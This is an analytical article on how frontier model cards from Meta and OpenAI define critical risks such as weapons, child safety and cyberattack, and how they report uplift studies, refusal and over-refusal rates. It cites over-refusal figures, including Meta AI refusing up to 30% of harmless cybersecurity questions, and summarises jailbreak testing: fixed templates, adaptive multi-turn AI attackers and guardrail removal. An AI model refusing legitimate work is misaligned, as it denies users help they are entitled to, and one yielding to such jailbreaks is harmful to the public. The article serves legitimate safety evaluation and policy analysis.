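# How frontier model cards define critical-risk harm categories and show that they are mitigated

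## What a model card reports, and how it separates standard from critical risks

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a machine learning model to describe what the model is for, how the developer tested it and what risks remain. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, it is often the fullest public account of safety testing. Developers use different names for these documents. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a "Model Card" for an image classifier and a "System Card" for GPT-6 Cyber, and Meta called the equivalent document for its 2026 model Muse Spark a "Safety & Preparedness Report". All of these count as model cards here.

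Most frontier model cards sort harms into two groups. Standard risks, such as harassment or hateful text, fall under the developer's ordinary content policy. Critical risks are the few that the developer singles out for extra testing because of their severity. These usually include cyberattacks and weapons capable of mass casualties, and some developers add child sexual abuse.

### From fairness tables to weapons tests

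Nine researchers, most of them at Google, proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018). Each card would be a record of one to two pages. The researchers were worried that models failed some people more than others, and that nobody found out until the models were in use. Commercial face recognition systems had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, and she and her colleagues went on to show that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. The proposed card therefore focused on performance figures broken down by age, sex, skin type and combinations of these. It also covered the model's details, its intended and out-of-scope uses, the data, the metrics, ethical considerations and caveats. The paper included example cards for a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments.

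Model cards spread widely within a few years. *What's documented in AI?* analyzed 32,000 of them in 2024 and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people download models.

Frontier model cards keep some sections of earlier model cards. Meta's *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E* card of April 2025, for example, still has entries for intended use, out-of-scope use and training data. But frontier cards can be much longer, and Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* runs past 150 pages. They can also change after publication. OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on three dates within four weeks of publishing it.

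The subject of model cards has also changed, which matters more than the change in length. Mitchell and colleagues worried that a model might work badly for some of the people it affects. The critical-risk part of a frontier card covers how useful the model would be to someone with bad intentions, so a high score is bad news. The 2018 template has no heading for this concern, which developers took from a different kind of document, the safety framework.

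A safety framework is a developer's standing policy that names severe risks, sets capability thresholds (stated levels of dangerous ability) and specifies what must happen when a model reaches one. The framework applies to every model the company builds, while a model card records how one model measured up. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, for example, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. When OpenAI revised that policy in April 2025, The Decoder reported that the company would publish safeguards reports as well as capabilities reports, and would base decisions to approve new models on both.

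A verdict in a model card applies only to one edition of a company's framework, and companies revise their frameworks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising its framework again. Anyone comparing two cards that the same company published a year apart should check whether the threshold changed between them.

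### The content track and the capability track

Meta's Muse Spark report explicitly separates the catastrophic domains, which Meta's framework governs, from content safety and behaviour, which it calls relevant to overall safety but outside the framework. Most frontier cards make a similar division, though recent ones also include a growing number of tests of the model's own conduct, such as deception, that don't fit neatly into either category.

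On the content track, the developer assembles prompts by policy category, runs them through the model and has each answer graded against the policy. The card then reports the share of answers that broke policy or the share that did not. OpenAI's December 2025 card for GPT-5.2 gives the version that reasons before answering 0.953 for "illicit", 0.953 for "violence" and 0.970 for "sexual/minors", where 1 would mean that no answer broke policy. A score of 0.953 means that roughly one answer in twenty broke policy, but OpenAI chose hard prompts for these tests and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

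A model that declined every request would score perfectly on a test of whether it refuses harmful ones, so developers also measure over-refusal, the declining of harmless requests. Outside testers do the same. The biosecurity group SecureBio found in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and correctly answered 99% of safe ones.

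On the capability track, developers instead assess whether the model could help someone cause mass harm that they could not cause otherwise. Uplift is the extra success a person has at a harmful task when using the model rather than other available tools. An uplift study measures this directly by comparing how far one group gets with the model and another gets with only ordinary tools. Such studies are slow and expensive, so developers rely heavily on substitutes such as expert-written questions and simulated tasks. Much of the concern is about beginners. Fortune (2025) explained OpenAI's phrase "novice uplift" as allowing people with limited scientific knowledge to create dangerous weapons. The evidence is seldom conclusive. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it had no definitive proof that the model met its threshold of meaningfully helping a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied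 the safeguards as a precaution.

If the answer is yes, or if the developer cannot rule it out, the developer then asks whether safeguards reduce the risk enough. The risk it judges to remain is the residual risk. Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. People at the company judge residual risk from many pieces of evidence; a grader cannot measure it by counting bad answers.

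Suppose, then, that a tester asks a model for help in making an explosive.

On the content track, the request about the explosive is one item in a category, probably "illicit" or "violence". The model passes if it refuses and fails if it gives a detailed answer, even if the instructions would not work or the same information is in a library. The developer then averages the result with the rest of the category, so the card reports a single rate and no separate result for the explosive.

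That one answer matters little on the capability track, where evaluators want to know whether a person would get further through the whole task with the model than with a search engine and some textbooks. A fluent answer full of mistakes, which clearly fails on the content track, is a sign of low capability here. A refusal passes on the content track, but here it is closer to a missing value because it doesn't show what the model could have done. Meta gives no chemical and biological capability scores for Claude Opus 4.6, a competitor's model, because that model refused too many of the questions. Developers can avoid this problem with their own models by testing a helpful-only version, which has little or no refusal training. If the model's help turned out to be substantial, the card would record a rating before safeguards, an account of the safeguards and a rating after them.

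In practice, developers might never assess explosives on the capability track. Meta lists CBRNE (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials) among the critical risks for Llama 4, but the tests it describes of whether the model could strengthen an attacker concern chemical and biological weapons. For CBRNE as a whole, Meta mentions only further attack tests and checks for violations of its content policies. OpenAI's three tracked areas do not include conventional explosives. This is probably because the frameworks focus on very large-scale harm. As a result, a violation rate may be the only published result that covers ordinary bombs.

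Meta lists child safety as a critical risk for Llama 4, but uplift is a poor measure of it because the output itself can be the harm. OpenAI scores "sexual/minors" in the same table as harassment. A critical risk can therefore be evaluated alongside standard content risks and receive more testing than they do.

The two tracks also differ in how much reasoning the model is allowed. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs content tests at the lowest reasoning setting it deploys, because that setting covers the vast majority of use, and capability tests at the maximum, to find an upper bound. Both choices are sensible for their purpose, but a good content score at the lowest setting is not enough to show how the same model behaves at the maximum.

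### Which part of the product refused?

Developers use safety training and system safeguards to prevent harmful answers. Safety training changes the model itself. It includes filtering the training data, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from graded attempts. System safeguards operate outside the model and include classifiers (separate programs that detect and block harmful text), account monitoring and limits on who gets access. OpenAI lists trained refusals, classifiers and the later detection and disruption of misuse as successive layers of safeguards for GPT-6 Astra.

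A user who receives a refusal usually cannot tell which layer produced it, and neither can a reader who sees only the product's refusal rate. Let *m* be the share of harmful requests that the trained model declines by itself, and *f* the share of the remainder that the surrounding filters catch. The refusal rate of the finished product is then

*R* = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *f*.

Meta reports that Muse Spark, tested as a deployed system, refused 98.0% of the prompts in BioTIER, the same set of biology prompts that SecureBio used. That figure could come from a model that declines 98% of the prompts with no filter, or from one that declines only half, with a filter that catches 96% of the rest. Further testing of the deployed system cannot show how much of the refusal rate comes from the model and how much from a filter.

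The difference matters when someone can use the model without the safeguards around it. An attacker who bypasses the classifier interacts with *m* alone, as does anyone who downloads an open model and runs it without a filter. Meta advises Llama 4 developers to add a filter but does not build one into the model.

Running the same test on a model and on the product built on it helps show how much protection the product's additional safeguards provide. Meta did this for cyber misuse, using automated attackers to try jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusal training. The attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time against Muse Spark itself and 8.2% against Meta AI, the assistant built on it. If the attacks were the same in both runs, the additional safeguards stopped about one in eleven of those that had beaten the model, so most of the resistance came from the model itself. Some attacks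 may have failed because the model was unable to do what they asked, rather than because of its safety training. Testing a helpful-only version, which lacks that training, would show whether this was the case.

OpenAI ran its main content tests for Astra without system-level safeguards, to check the model's underlying behaviour. It says its jailbreak tests measure only "one layer" of the whole. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques. These results are useful evidence about training, but they don't show the refusal rate customers would encounter, which should be higher.

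Both practices are defensible. A figure for the whole product is evidence of what a user can extract from it today, and there is a good case for building products that don't depend on any single layer of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) argues for such overlapping layers and says that the company relies on different ones at different stages of development. A figure for the model alone is evidence of what protection would remain if the other layers failed. Problems arise when a card mixes the two kinds of figure. In Meta's summary of Muse Spark, an asterisk marks the refusal rates that come from the deployed system, while the jailbreak figures nearby are for the model alone. A document's title does not reliably indicate which was tested. OpenAI's "system card" for Astra rests largely on tests of the model alone, whereas for Llama 4's "model card" Meta tested common uses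 on the model together with Llama Guard, its filter for prompts and answers.

The same question applies to red teaming, in which simulated attackers, human or automated, try to make a system misbehave. For Llama 4, Meta set its red team's goals with help from specialists in the critical risk areas, and used the team's findings to improve its benchmarks and safety training data. Red teaming is good at finding vulnerabilities, but a report that the team found few means little unless the reader also knows whether it attacked the model or the product, and how long it had.

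### Three meanings of "critical"

The word "critical" causes some confusion because three companies use it for three different things. In the Llama 4 card, Meta applies it to subjects such as weapons, child safety and cyberattack, which it calls "critical risk areas" because they deserve additional attention, whatever the model is capable of.

OpenAI and Google use "critical" differently. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI defines two capability levels. High covers abilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical, the higher level, covers those that could open unprecedented new ones. Google uses "critical capability level" for any threshold of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes measures against it.

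Meta treated cyberattack as a critical risk for Llama 4 and concluded after testing that the models did not plausibly enable catastrophic cyber outcomes. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level in the same field, which means that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

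## Llama 4: weapons, child safety and cyberattack named as critical risks

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on April 5, 2025, with one card for both. Developers who accepted the licence could download the models and run them on their own hardware. Meta has since changed its card format and rates weapons risk before and after safeguards, as in its Muse Spark report. But the Llama 4 card sets its critical risks apart unusually clearly, which makes it easy to check what evidence Meta gave for each.

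Meta aligned the Llama 4 models' safety for "a standard set of risks" and left developers to handle the rest by defining their own policies and adding the safeguards their products need. The model card's section on safeguards doesn't list the standard risks, but it names three critical risk areas: CBRNE helpfulness, child safety and cyber attack enablement.

A plausible reason for this arrangement, which Meta does not state explicitly, is that different products need different policies on violence, but hardly any legitimate product needs a looser policy on chemical weapons or child abuse. One strict policy on violence would suit neither a crime-fiction app nor a homework helper. Cyberattack fits this explanation less well, because security firms have good reasons to want a model that finds flaws in software.

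### What Meta did and what it found

For each area, Meta's description of its work is much longer than its account of the results.

| Critical area | What Meta did | What Meta found |
|---|---|---|
| CBRNE | Ran expert-designed and other targeted evaluations for chemical and biological weapons; ran further red teaming and checks for policy violations | Not stated |
| Child safety | Filtered the training data; had experts assess the trained model; used their assessment to guide more fine-tuning and red teaming; extended its benchmarks to multiple images and languages | Not stated |
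| Cyberattack | Worked out which abilities an attacker would need from a model; built challenges to test for them; ran these on Llama 4 and peer models | No risk "plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes" |

Meta's model card gives no figures for any of the three areas, such as how often the models answered questions about weapons. Meta does give figures for other things in the card, including Maverick's score of 80.5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and the 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions from training.

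Meta says it assessed whether Llama 4 could meaningfully increase what attackers can do with chemical and biological weapons, but it doesn't report what it found. Meta was probably satisfied with the result, since it presumably would not have released the models for download if it had found a large effect, though outsiders can't check this inference.

The child safety entry describes a sensible cycle of assessment and retraining but gives no threshold, so readers cannot tell what result would have delayed the release.

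The card gives a conclusion only for cyberattacks, and the word "catastrophic" makes that conclusion narrow. A model could really help a fraudster or a small extortion gang without coming close to enabling a catastrophe. The wording resembles that of Meta's Frontier AI Framework, whose version 1.1 is concerned with models that can carry a threat scenario through to a catastrophic outcome. The card does not mention this framework, so readers can't tell whether Meta applied its thresholds. It also omits the peer models' results, so the comparison with them is of no use to outsiders.

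### Fine-tuning and red teaming

Any evidence that safety training covered the three critical areas would most naturally appear in the passage on fine-tuning. Meta says the main purpose of this training was to reduce developers' workload by giving them a model that was safe enough to use immediately. It combined data written by people at its vendors with synthetic data, and used classifiers to select good examples.

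Most of the rest is about over-refusal. Meta put "great emphasis" on reducing refusals of harmless prompts. It also trained the models to sound less preachy and recommends system prompts (standing instructions from the developer) to reduce false refusals further. Its sample system prompt tells the model not to refuse questions about political and social issues. The training data included adversarial prompts, but Meta does not specify which harms they covered, and it does not mention weapons, child abuse or cyberattack in this passage.

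Meta was right to work on over-refusal, but when a developer trains a model to refuse less, readers need evidence that it still refuses dangerous requests. The Llama 4 card gives neither violation rates nor false refusal rates. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on the previous generation, plotted one against the other and compared Llama 3 with competitors on both. It also showed how the trade-off varied with model size, with the smallest model needing a larger share of safety data than the 70B model to reach comparable safety.

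The red-teaming passage relates more directly to the critical areas, since specialists in them helped choose the attackers' goals. The team consisted of experts in cybersecurity, adversarial machine learning and integrity (the enforcement of content rules), along with multilingual content specialists. Meta lists no chemists or biologists, though its outside specialists may have filled that gap. It also does not report how many attacks the team tried, how many succeeded, or whether retraining fixed the weaknesses. The Llama 3 paper gave slightly more detail, reporting that long conversations largely led to more harmful answers.

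Child safety is the only critical risk that Meta links to specific training measures. Meta filtered data before training and fine-tuned the model again afterwards, but it gives no before-and-after comparison. For chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) risks, it describes tests but no mitigations.

The cyber conclusion rests on what the models can do, not on refusal training. That potentially makes it the strongest of the three for a downloadable model, since users can remove refusals more easily than they can add expertise. Unfortunately, Meta published no results to support it.

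### Where the list came from

Meta had used nearly the same list for its previous models. Meta's *Responsible AI*, a post about Llama 3, gives weapons, cyberattacks and child exploitation as examples of the risk areas the company had tested. *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly*, which Meta published when it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, has separate entries for cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, child safety and privacy. The Llama 4 list of critical areas does not include privacy.

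Meta never explained how it chose the areas, but its documents contain some clues. It presented its work on child safety as following the Safety by Design principles of Thorn, a child-protection organisation, and All Tech Is Human. For cyber, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), the paper on Meta's suite of security tests, cites concerns raised by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and in the White House's voluntary AI commitments. The list looks more like a collection of harms that governments and campaigners were already worried about than the product of a single definition of severity. This would explain why it includes child safety alongside two areas in which uplift is the main concern.

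Meta's later Advanced AI Scaling Framework drops child safety and covers a more uniform set of risks: catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control.

### The 2024 uplift studies

With Llama 3.1, Meta had published two studies that tried to measure uplift in people, one on weapons and one on hacking.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the weapons study, in which teams of two spent six hours writing a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack. Some teams had no formal training, while others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. The control teams had only the internet, and the remaining teams also had Llama 3 with web search, code execution and a library of hundreds of scientific papers. Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored the plans on measures such as scientific accuracy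 and likelihood of success, using a structured procedure to reduce the scorers' bias and disagreement.

The teams with Llama 3 did not score significantly higher. This was also true for each model size, 70B and 405B, and for chemical and biological plans considered separately. Meta concluded that there was a low risk that releasing the models would increase the danger from chemical or biological attacks.

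This study tested uplift directly, but the published account leaves out the number of participants and the size of the difference between the groups. Meta says it ran a power analysis, which calculates how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size, but it doesn't specify the effect size. "No significant uplift" could therefore mean that the groups scored almost the same, or that the groups with Llama 3 did somewhat better but the scores varied too much to rule out chance.

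Other studies of the time had the same difficulty. In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reviewed the evidence and found that every study with an internet comparison had reported a non-significant increase in risk. One of them, by Mouton and colleagues, had 45 participants. Such results from several small studies are compatible with either no effect or a modest effect that none of the studies was large enough to detect.

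The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, objected in *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* that it saw no evidence that Meta had tested the model's help with biological weapons after removing its guardrails. Researchers had already removed Llama 2's guardrails for $200. The criticism seems fair for the weapons study, because Meta doesn't specify whether participants used a version with refusal training. If they did, some of the null result may reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability. A later trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), gave one group of novices frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off, so at least the classifiers couldn't hide the models' abilities.

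Meta was more careful about this in its cyber tests. Wan and colleagues tested Llama 3's phishing skill using helpful-only versions of the model, and used an "unmoderated" 405B model for the uplift study.

That study is also far better documented. Of 141 Meta employees who volunteered, 62 completed it: 31 experts in offensive security and 31 people with technical backgrounds who were classed as novices. Everyone spent an hour on a simulated hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on another of similar difficulty with Llama 3 as well. The researchers counted how many of four phases each person completed and how long each phase took.

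Novices completed 22% more phases with the model and were about nine minutes faster per phase. Experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge in either hour. The experts' comments were mixed, and one expert was relieved that the AI did as badly at the task as they did.

The researchers randomised which challenge came first, but everyone worked for an hour without the model before working with it, so practice could have inflated the apparent benefit. Sessions that ran into participants' meetings and a reluctance to interrupt the model's long answers could have hidden a benefit. Wan and colleagues acknowledge these problems and warn that the study could detect only large effects. The 22% improvement among 31 novices is therefore weak evidence of uplift and not good evidence against it.

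In its public post, Meta summarised the study by stating that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" from Llama 3.1 405B in any of its tests of cyber risk to third parties. Meta left out the limits on what the study could detect.

The Llama 4 card gives less detail about testing for chemical and biological weapons risks than Meta's 2024 post did. In that post, Meta wrote that it had performed uplift testing to determine whether the model could meaningfully increase attackers' capabilities with these weapons "compared to the use of the internet". The Llama 4 card, published in 2025, has a nearly identical sentence, but it replaces uplift testing with "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" and drops the comparison with the internet. The card also omits the finding that followed in the post and doesn't mention teams, skill levels, hours or scoring. Meta may have run another human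 study for Llama 4 or relied on written questions, since the new wording would fit either.

In its discussion of cyberattacks, the Llama 4 card does not mention the volunteers or the search-engine baseline. The standard also changed, from providing no meaningful uplift in 2024 to not plausibly enabling a catastrophe in 2025, which is easier for a model to meet.

Detailed figures matter partly because they let outsiders notice problems. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the 405B model complied with 10.4% of malicious prompts in a test of code-interpreter abuse. Wan and colleagues, apparently using the same set of prompts, put the rate at 1%. The difference may have a good explanation, such as a change in the model or the grading, but nobody could ask about it if Meta had published only a conclusion.

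### The same harms in Llama Guard's list

Llama Guard, Meta's filter, treats the same harms differently. Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* card lists 14 hazard categories, 13 of which follow a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Child sexual exploitation is the fourth category and indiscriminate weapons the ninth, between intellectual property and hate. Hacking comes under non-violent crimes, together with fraud, theft and arson, although Meta added a separate fourteenth category for the abuse of code interpreters.

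This is probably the best available guide to what Meta meant by a standard set of risks. Meta based its internal safety benchmarks for Llama 3 heavily on the MLCommons categories, and in the Llama 4 card it urges other developers to adopt such taxonomies. If the standard set did follow those categories, the three critical areas were mostly standard risks that Meta examined a second time with different tests.

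A flat list suits a filter because every category needs a definition that a classifier can apply to a single prompt or answer, and a common taxonomy makes it easier for companies to compare their work. The weapons definition clearly covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons. But it applies to any answer that enables, encourages or endorses the creation of such a weapon and does not depend on uplift, so an answer that only praises a weapons programme breaks the rule just as one with real technical content does.

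The scoring also gives every harm category equal weight. Meta reports that, on English text, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of the violating answers and wrongly flagged 11% of the acceptable ones. Both figures are averages over the 13 MLCommons categories, so a missed answer about weapons counts no more than a missed defamatory one. If the share of violating weapons answers that the filter caught fell by 50 percentage points, the average would drop by only about four points.

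Meta did publish results by category for the previous version of the filter. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that screening both prompts and answers with Llama Guard 3 cut the 405B model's violations by 59% for child sexual exploitation, compared with 91% for hate and 100% for defamation. The table doesn't include the starting rates, so readers can't tell how many violations remained. A small reduction might even mean that the model already refused the easy cases and left only difficult ones for the filter. Filtering also roughly doubled the rate of false refusals.

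Meta provided this breakdown to help developers decide which categories to turn on or off. Developers must still follow Meta's acceptable use policy, but the software lets them turn off the weapons category as easily as the elections category.

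## Muse Spark: weapons risk measured before and after safeguards

Meta published far more evidence about Muse Spark, a closed model that people use through Meta AI, than it had about Llama 4. Meta's report of April 28, 2026 covers what the model could do to help with chemical and biological weapons without its safeguards, and how often the finished product refused to help. Several results are unflattering to Meta, and a few of the numbers contradict each other.

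### How Meta reaches a "high risk" rating

Meta assessed Muse Spark under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meta's post *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (April 8, 2026) introduced the framework as a more rigorous version of the earlier Frontier AI Framework. The new framework covers chemical and biological risks and cybersecurity, and adds loss of control as a third domain. In the post, Meta places child safety under its long-standing safety policies, alongside violence and criminal wrongdoing.

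Within each domain, Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes. There are three for chemical and biological weapons:

- CB-1 is the spread of low- or medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill.
- CB-2 is the spread of high-impact weapons, comparable to known agents, to highly skilled people.
- CB-3 is the development by highly skilled people of high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities.

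Anthropic also uses the labels CB-1 and CB-2, but for its own thresholds. To interpret a statement that a model has or hasn't reached "CB-2", the reader therefore needs to know which company's threshold it refers to.

Meta then lists five threat scenarios, each a route to one of the three outcomes. In one CB-1 scenario, a small group without much training gains enough scientific ability to complete complex laboratory work. If releasing the model could substantially contribute to any one scenario, Meta rates the model "high risk" and may release it only with safeguards that bring the residual risk down to "moderate or lower". Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk were the key decision-makers on the ratings.

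Meta sets no test score that triggers a "high risk" rating for weapons, but it does give reference figures for loss of control. One is a 60% medal rate on a set of machine-learning competitions. Muse Spark's rate was 15.8%, one of several reasons Meta rated its loss-of-control risk "moderate or lower". The weapons rating depends more on judgement, and when in doubt, Meta assumes the higher risk. Meta did not find that Muse Spark would help an attacker, but could not rule it out.

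The rating also depends on how people can use the model. Meta AI is a chat product, and at launch developers could not connect their own software to Muse Spark. Meta therefore concentrated on CB-1 and CB-2 and postponed a full assessment of CB-3, the worst of its three outcomes, although it believes the model may show similar risks there. This order is reasonable because the most advanced biological tasks depend on specialist software that a chat user can't connect.

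### What the model could do without safeguards

Some of the capability tests cover dual-use science, which is useful to both legitimate researchers and attackers. Muse Spark scored 54.4% on molecular biology, 49.7% on virology and 55.7% on human pathogens in three tests of practical biology developed by SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Meta says these scores are well above the expert baseline.

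Meta also ran the tests on Llama 4 Maverick, so outsiders can see some of the evidence missing from the Llama 4 card. Maverick scored 26.1% on the virology test, about half of Muse Spark's score. The two models are much closer on an older multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, at 85.9% and 88.4%, but frontier models have largely saturated that test.

Meta acknowledges that it is hard to know what score on a dual-use test would show that a model is useful in a real attack. It therefore worked with Faculty, an outside consultancy, on 44 tasks that represent bottlenecks, the obstacles that would otherwise deter an attacker or limit their success. The operational tasks cover non-scientific work such as planning. Meta ran all 44 tasks on a helpful-only version of Muse Spark and on three open-weight models, which it doesn't name.

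| Type of bottleneck | Muse Spark, helpful-only | Strongest open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Biological | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Operational | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

The table shows the number of tasks on which the model's answers averaged at least 50% of the available points. Meta sampled up to ten answers per task, and another AI model graded them against a rubric that experts had validated. Help counted as "possibly enabling" at an average of 50% and "likely enabling" at 70%.

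Meta's text gives the biological result as 53%, but its summary table and chart give 50%. The 50% figure is almost certainly correct, because no whole number of tasks out of 16 comes to 53%.

These scores could be too high or too low. The grading lists also included "critical failure" conditions, but Meta left them out of the results because experts disagreed about how to define them. An answer could therefore get 70% of the points and still contain a mistake that would ruin the attempt. But the model had no internet access or other tools, so Meta calls the results a lower bound. Even the helpful-only version refused fairly often, and Meta had to rewrite its standing instructions to get usable answers.

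The totals also don't measure what share of an attacker's problems Muse Spark would solve. Meta favoured tasks where AI seemed likely to help, and several of the chemical tasks shared a format, so they are not fully independent. Nobody attempted a task with and without the model, as volunteers did in Meta's 2024 studies. A second group of consultants reviewed some of the tasks and answers and agreed that the model without safeguards could lower barriers for attackers.

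The strongest open-weight model passed 29 of the 44 tasks, compared with Muse Spark's 30. Uplift depends on what other tools are available, so Muse Spark may add very little to what people can already download for free. The comparison is imperfect because the open-weight model also graded the answers, including its own. Meta did not use this argument to lower its rating and focused on Muse Spark's absolute performance. This seems to me the right policy for a safety framework, because otherwise every developer could point to somebody else's model and no model would ever count as high risk.

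On the strength of both sets of tests, Meta concluded that Muse Spark without safeguards was "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons.

### How often the finished product refuses

Meta responded with several layers of safeguards. Meta AI refuses dangerous requests, and other systems detect and deter persistent misuse and monitor a user's requests over time for worrying patterns. Meta withholds details of these safeguards to avoid weakening them, and it publishes figures only for refusals. The public case for lowering the rating from "high" to "moderate or lower" therefore rests mostly on the following refusal results.

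| Test | Share refused by Meta AI |
|---|---|
| BioTIER: 501 biology prompts | 98.0% |
| Virology: 63 questions labelled for refusal | 86.7% |
| Human pathogens: 87 questions labelled for refusal | 94.3% |
| Chemical agents: Meta's own set, preliminary version | 99.4% |
| BioTIER in other languages | 97.8% |
| Chemical agents in other languages | 99.2% |
| BioTIER with five fixed attacks | 92.6% to 99.2% |
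| Chemical agents with five fixed attacks | 99.4% to 100% |

BioTIER covers regulated pathogens and toxins, research that someone could repurpose to make a pathogen more dangerous, and knowledge that could directly enable a catastrophic attack. Meta AI refused 98.0% of the 501 prompts and answered about ten. The virology and pathogen questions come from the same tests that Meta used to measure capability, and SecureBio labelled the ones that a model should refuse. Meta AI did worst on virology, where it answered more than one in eight of the labelled questions.

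The figures for other languages are averages over groups of languages, so a weak result in one of them could go unnoticed.

In a fixed attack, the tester applies the same template to every prompt, such as rewriting the request as a poem. Meta's standard for accepting the remaining risk requires substantial refusal or safe answers against a typical collection of these attacks. This standard is not demanding, because developers can train against public templates and a determined attacker will change approach after each refusal. Meta says it plans to investigate such adaptive attacks for chemical and biological requests, but it gives no results.

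### Adaptive attackers and the effect of the product

Meta did test adaptive attacks on a more general set of harms. It used 202 harmful requests in ten areas, adapted from StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak benchmark. Testers first made each request directly, then tried increasingly sophisticated attacks until one worked. The last attacker was an AI model that could converse for up to five turns and learn from its failed attempts.

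By the end of this sequence, the attacks had succeeded for 44.6% of the requests to Muse Spark, or about 90 of the 202. The rate was 37.6% for GPT-5.4, 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 81.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta's manual checks had found that up to 30% of the apparent successes under the original grading were false alarms, so it added a second grader to remove them from these rates.

The results don't directly measure the risk from weapons, because Meta does not break them down by harm and assumed an attacker who could send automated requests, which Meta AI's users could not easily do. They do show how far a model's resistance can fall once attackers adapt, and there is no published result of this kind for the weapons safeguards.

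Human testers had less success. A team from HandshakeAI spent about 149 hours and broke Meta AI in 9 of 58 attempts. After Meta made improvements, the team retried 34 lines of attack that had worked on earlier versions, and two succeeded. The team prioritized sexual, violent and non-violent crimes and self-harm, so these results also provide little evidence about chemical and biological weapons.

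The finished product did worse than the model alone on the adapted StrongREJECT test. The attacks succeeded for 52.0% of requests to Meta AI in Thinking mode, compared with 44.6% for Muse Spark. Meta traced most of the difference to the product's system prompt, which made the model more willing to comply with requests and sometimes conflicted with its safety training. The product's rate had been 63% before Meta revised that prompt.

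The simple formula for a product's refusal rate assumes that the layers around a model do not change how often the model itself refuses. Here the system prompt made the model refuse less, and the filters did not make up for it. On other tests the additional layers helped enormously:

| Test (lower is safer) | Muse Spark alone | Meta AI, Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted StrongREJECT, all attacks | 44.6% | 52.0% |
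| Direct requests for help with cyberattacks | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Harmful requests that set off a search | 18.3% | 1.1% |
| Requests to manipulate a simulated victim | 68.8% | 0.1% |

This range is too wide to show how much the product's layers contribute to weapons refusals, and Meta gives no BioTIER or chemical refusal rates for the model alone. Meta used the helpful-only version for capability tests when refusals were frequent enough to distort the results, but its charts indicate that it used the ordinary model for the virology test. The ordinary model presumably answered most of those questions, yet Meta AI refused 86.7% of the ones labelled for refusal. The test used multiple choice for capability and free responses for refusals, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the protection on virology comes from the product's layers.

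### The cost in refused harmless requests

The additional layers also make Meta AI refuse more legitimate requests. Muse Spark alone refused 11.0% of harmless cybersecurity questions. In Meta AI, the rate rose to 17.6% in Thinking mode and 30.3% in Instant mode, the default. Meta accepts that the product's defences may be too aggressive for these questions. The rates for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from 2.4% to 10.5%.

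On OR-Bench, a public test of over-refusal, the model alone refused 8.0% of harmless prompts. According to Meta's summary, Instant mode reduced this to 5.1%, but the detailed table lists that figure for Thinking mode and shows that Instant mode refused 11.2%, more than the model alone. The error makes a drawback of the default product look like an advantage.

Meta reports no over-refusal rate for biology or chemistry, even though it most wants the product to refuse in these subjects. A biology student or a vaccine researcher can't tell from the report how often Meta AI will refuse an ordinary question. Meta says it may explore giving verified researchers access to some dual-use capabilities, which would reduce unnecessary refusals for specialists.

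### Are the comparisons with rivals fair?

Meta claims state-of-the-art refusals for Muse Spark in chemistry and biology. On BioTIER, Meta's chart shows 98.0% for Meta AI, 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 74.7% for GPT-5.4 and 61.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta tested its own finished product, with its system prompt and filters, but tested the rival models through cloud providers' developer APIs, which don't include any extra protections in the rivals' own apps.

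Meta AI's lead of 2.6 percentage points over Claude is weak evidence that Meta's safeguards are better, because Claude's consumer app may have a filter that would stop more of the BioTIER prompts. Meta's data don't show whether such a filter exists or how well it works. If it stopped half of the prompts that Claude answered, Claude's refusal rate would be 97.7%, almost the same as Meta AI's. The leads over GPT-5.4 and Gemini are large enough that they might remain in a fairer test.

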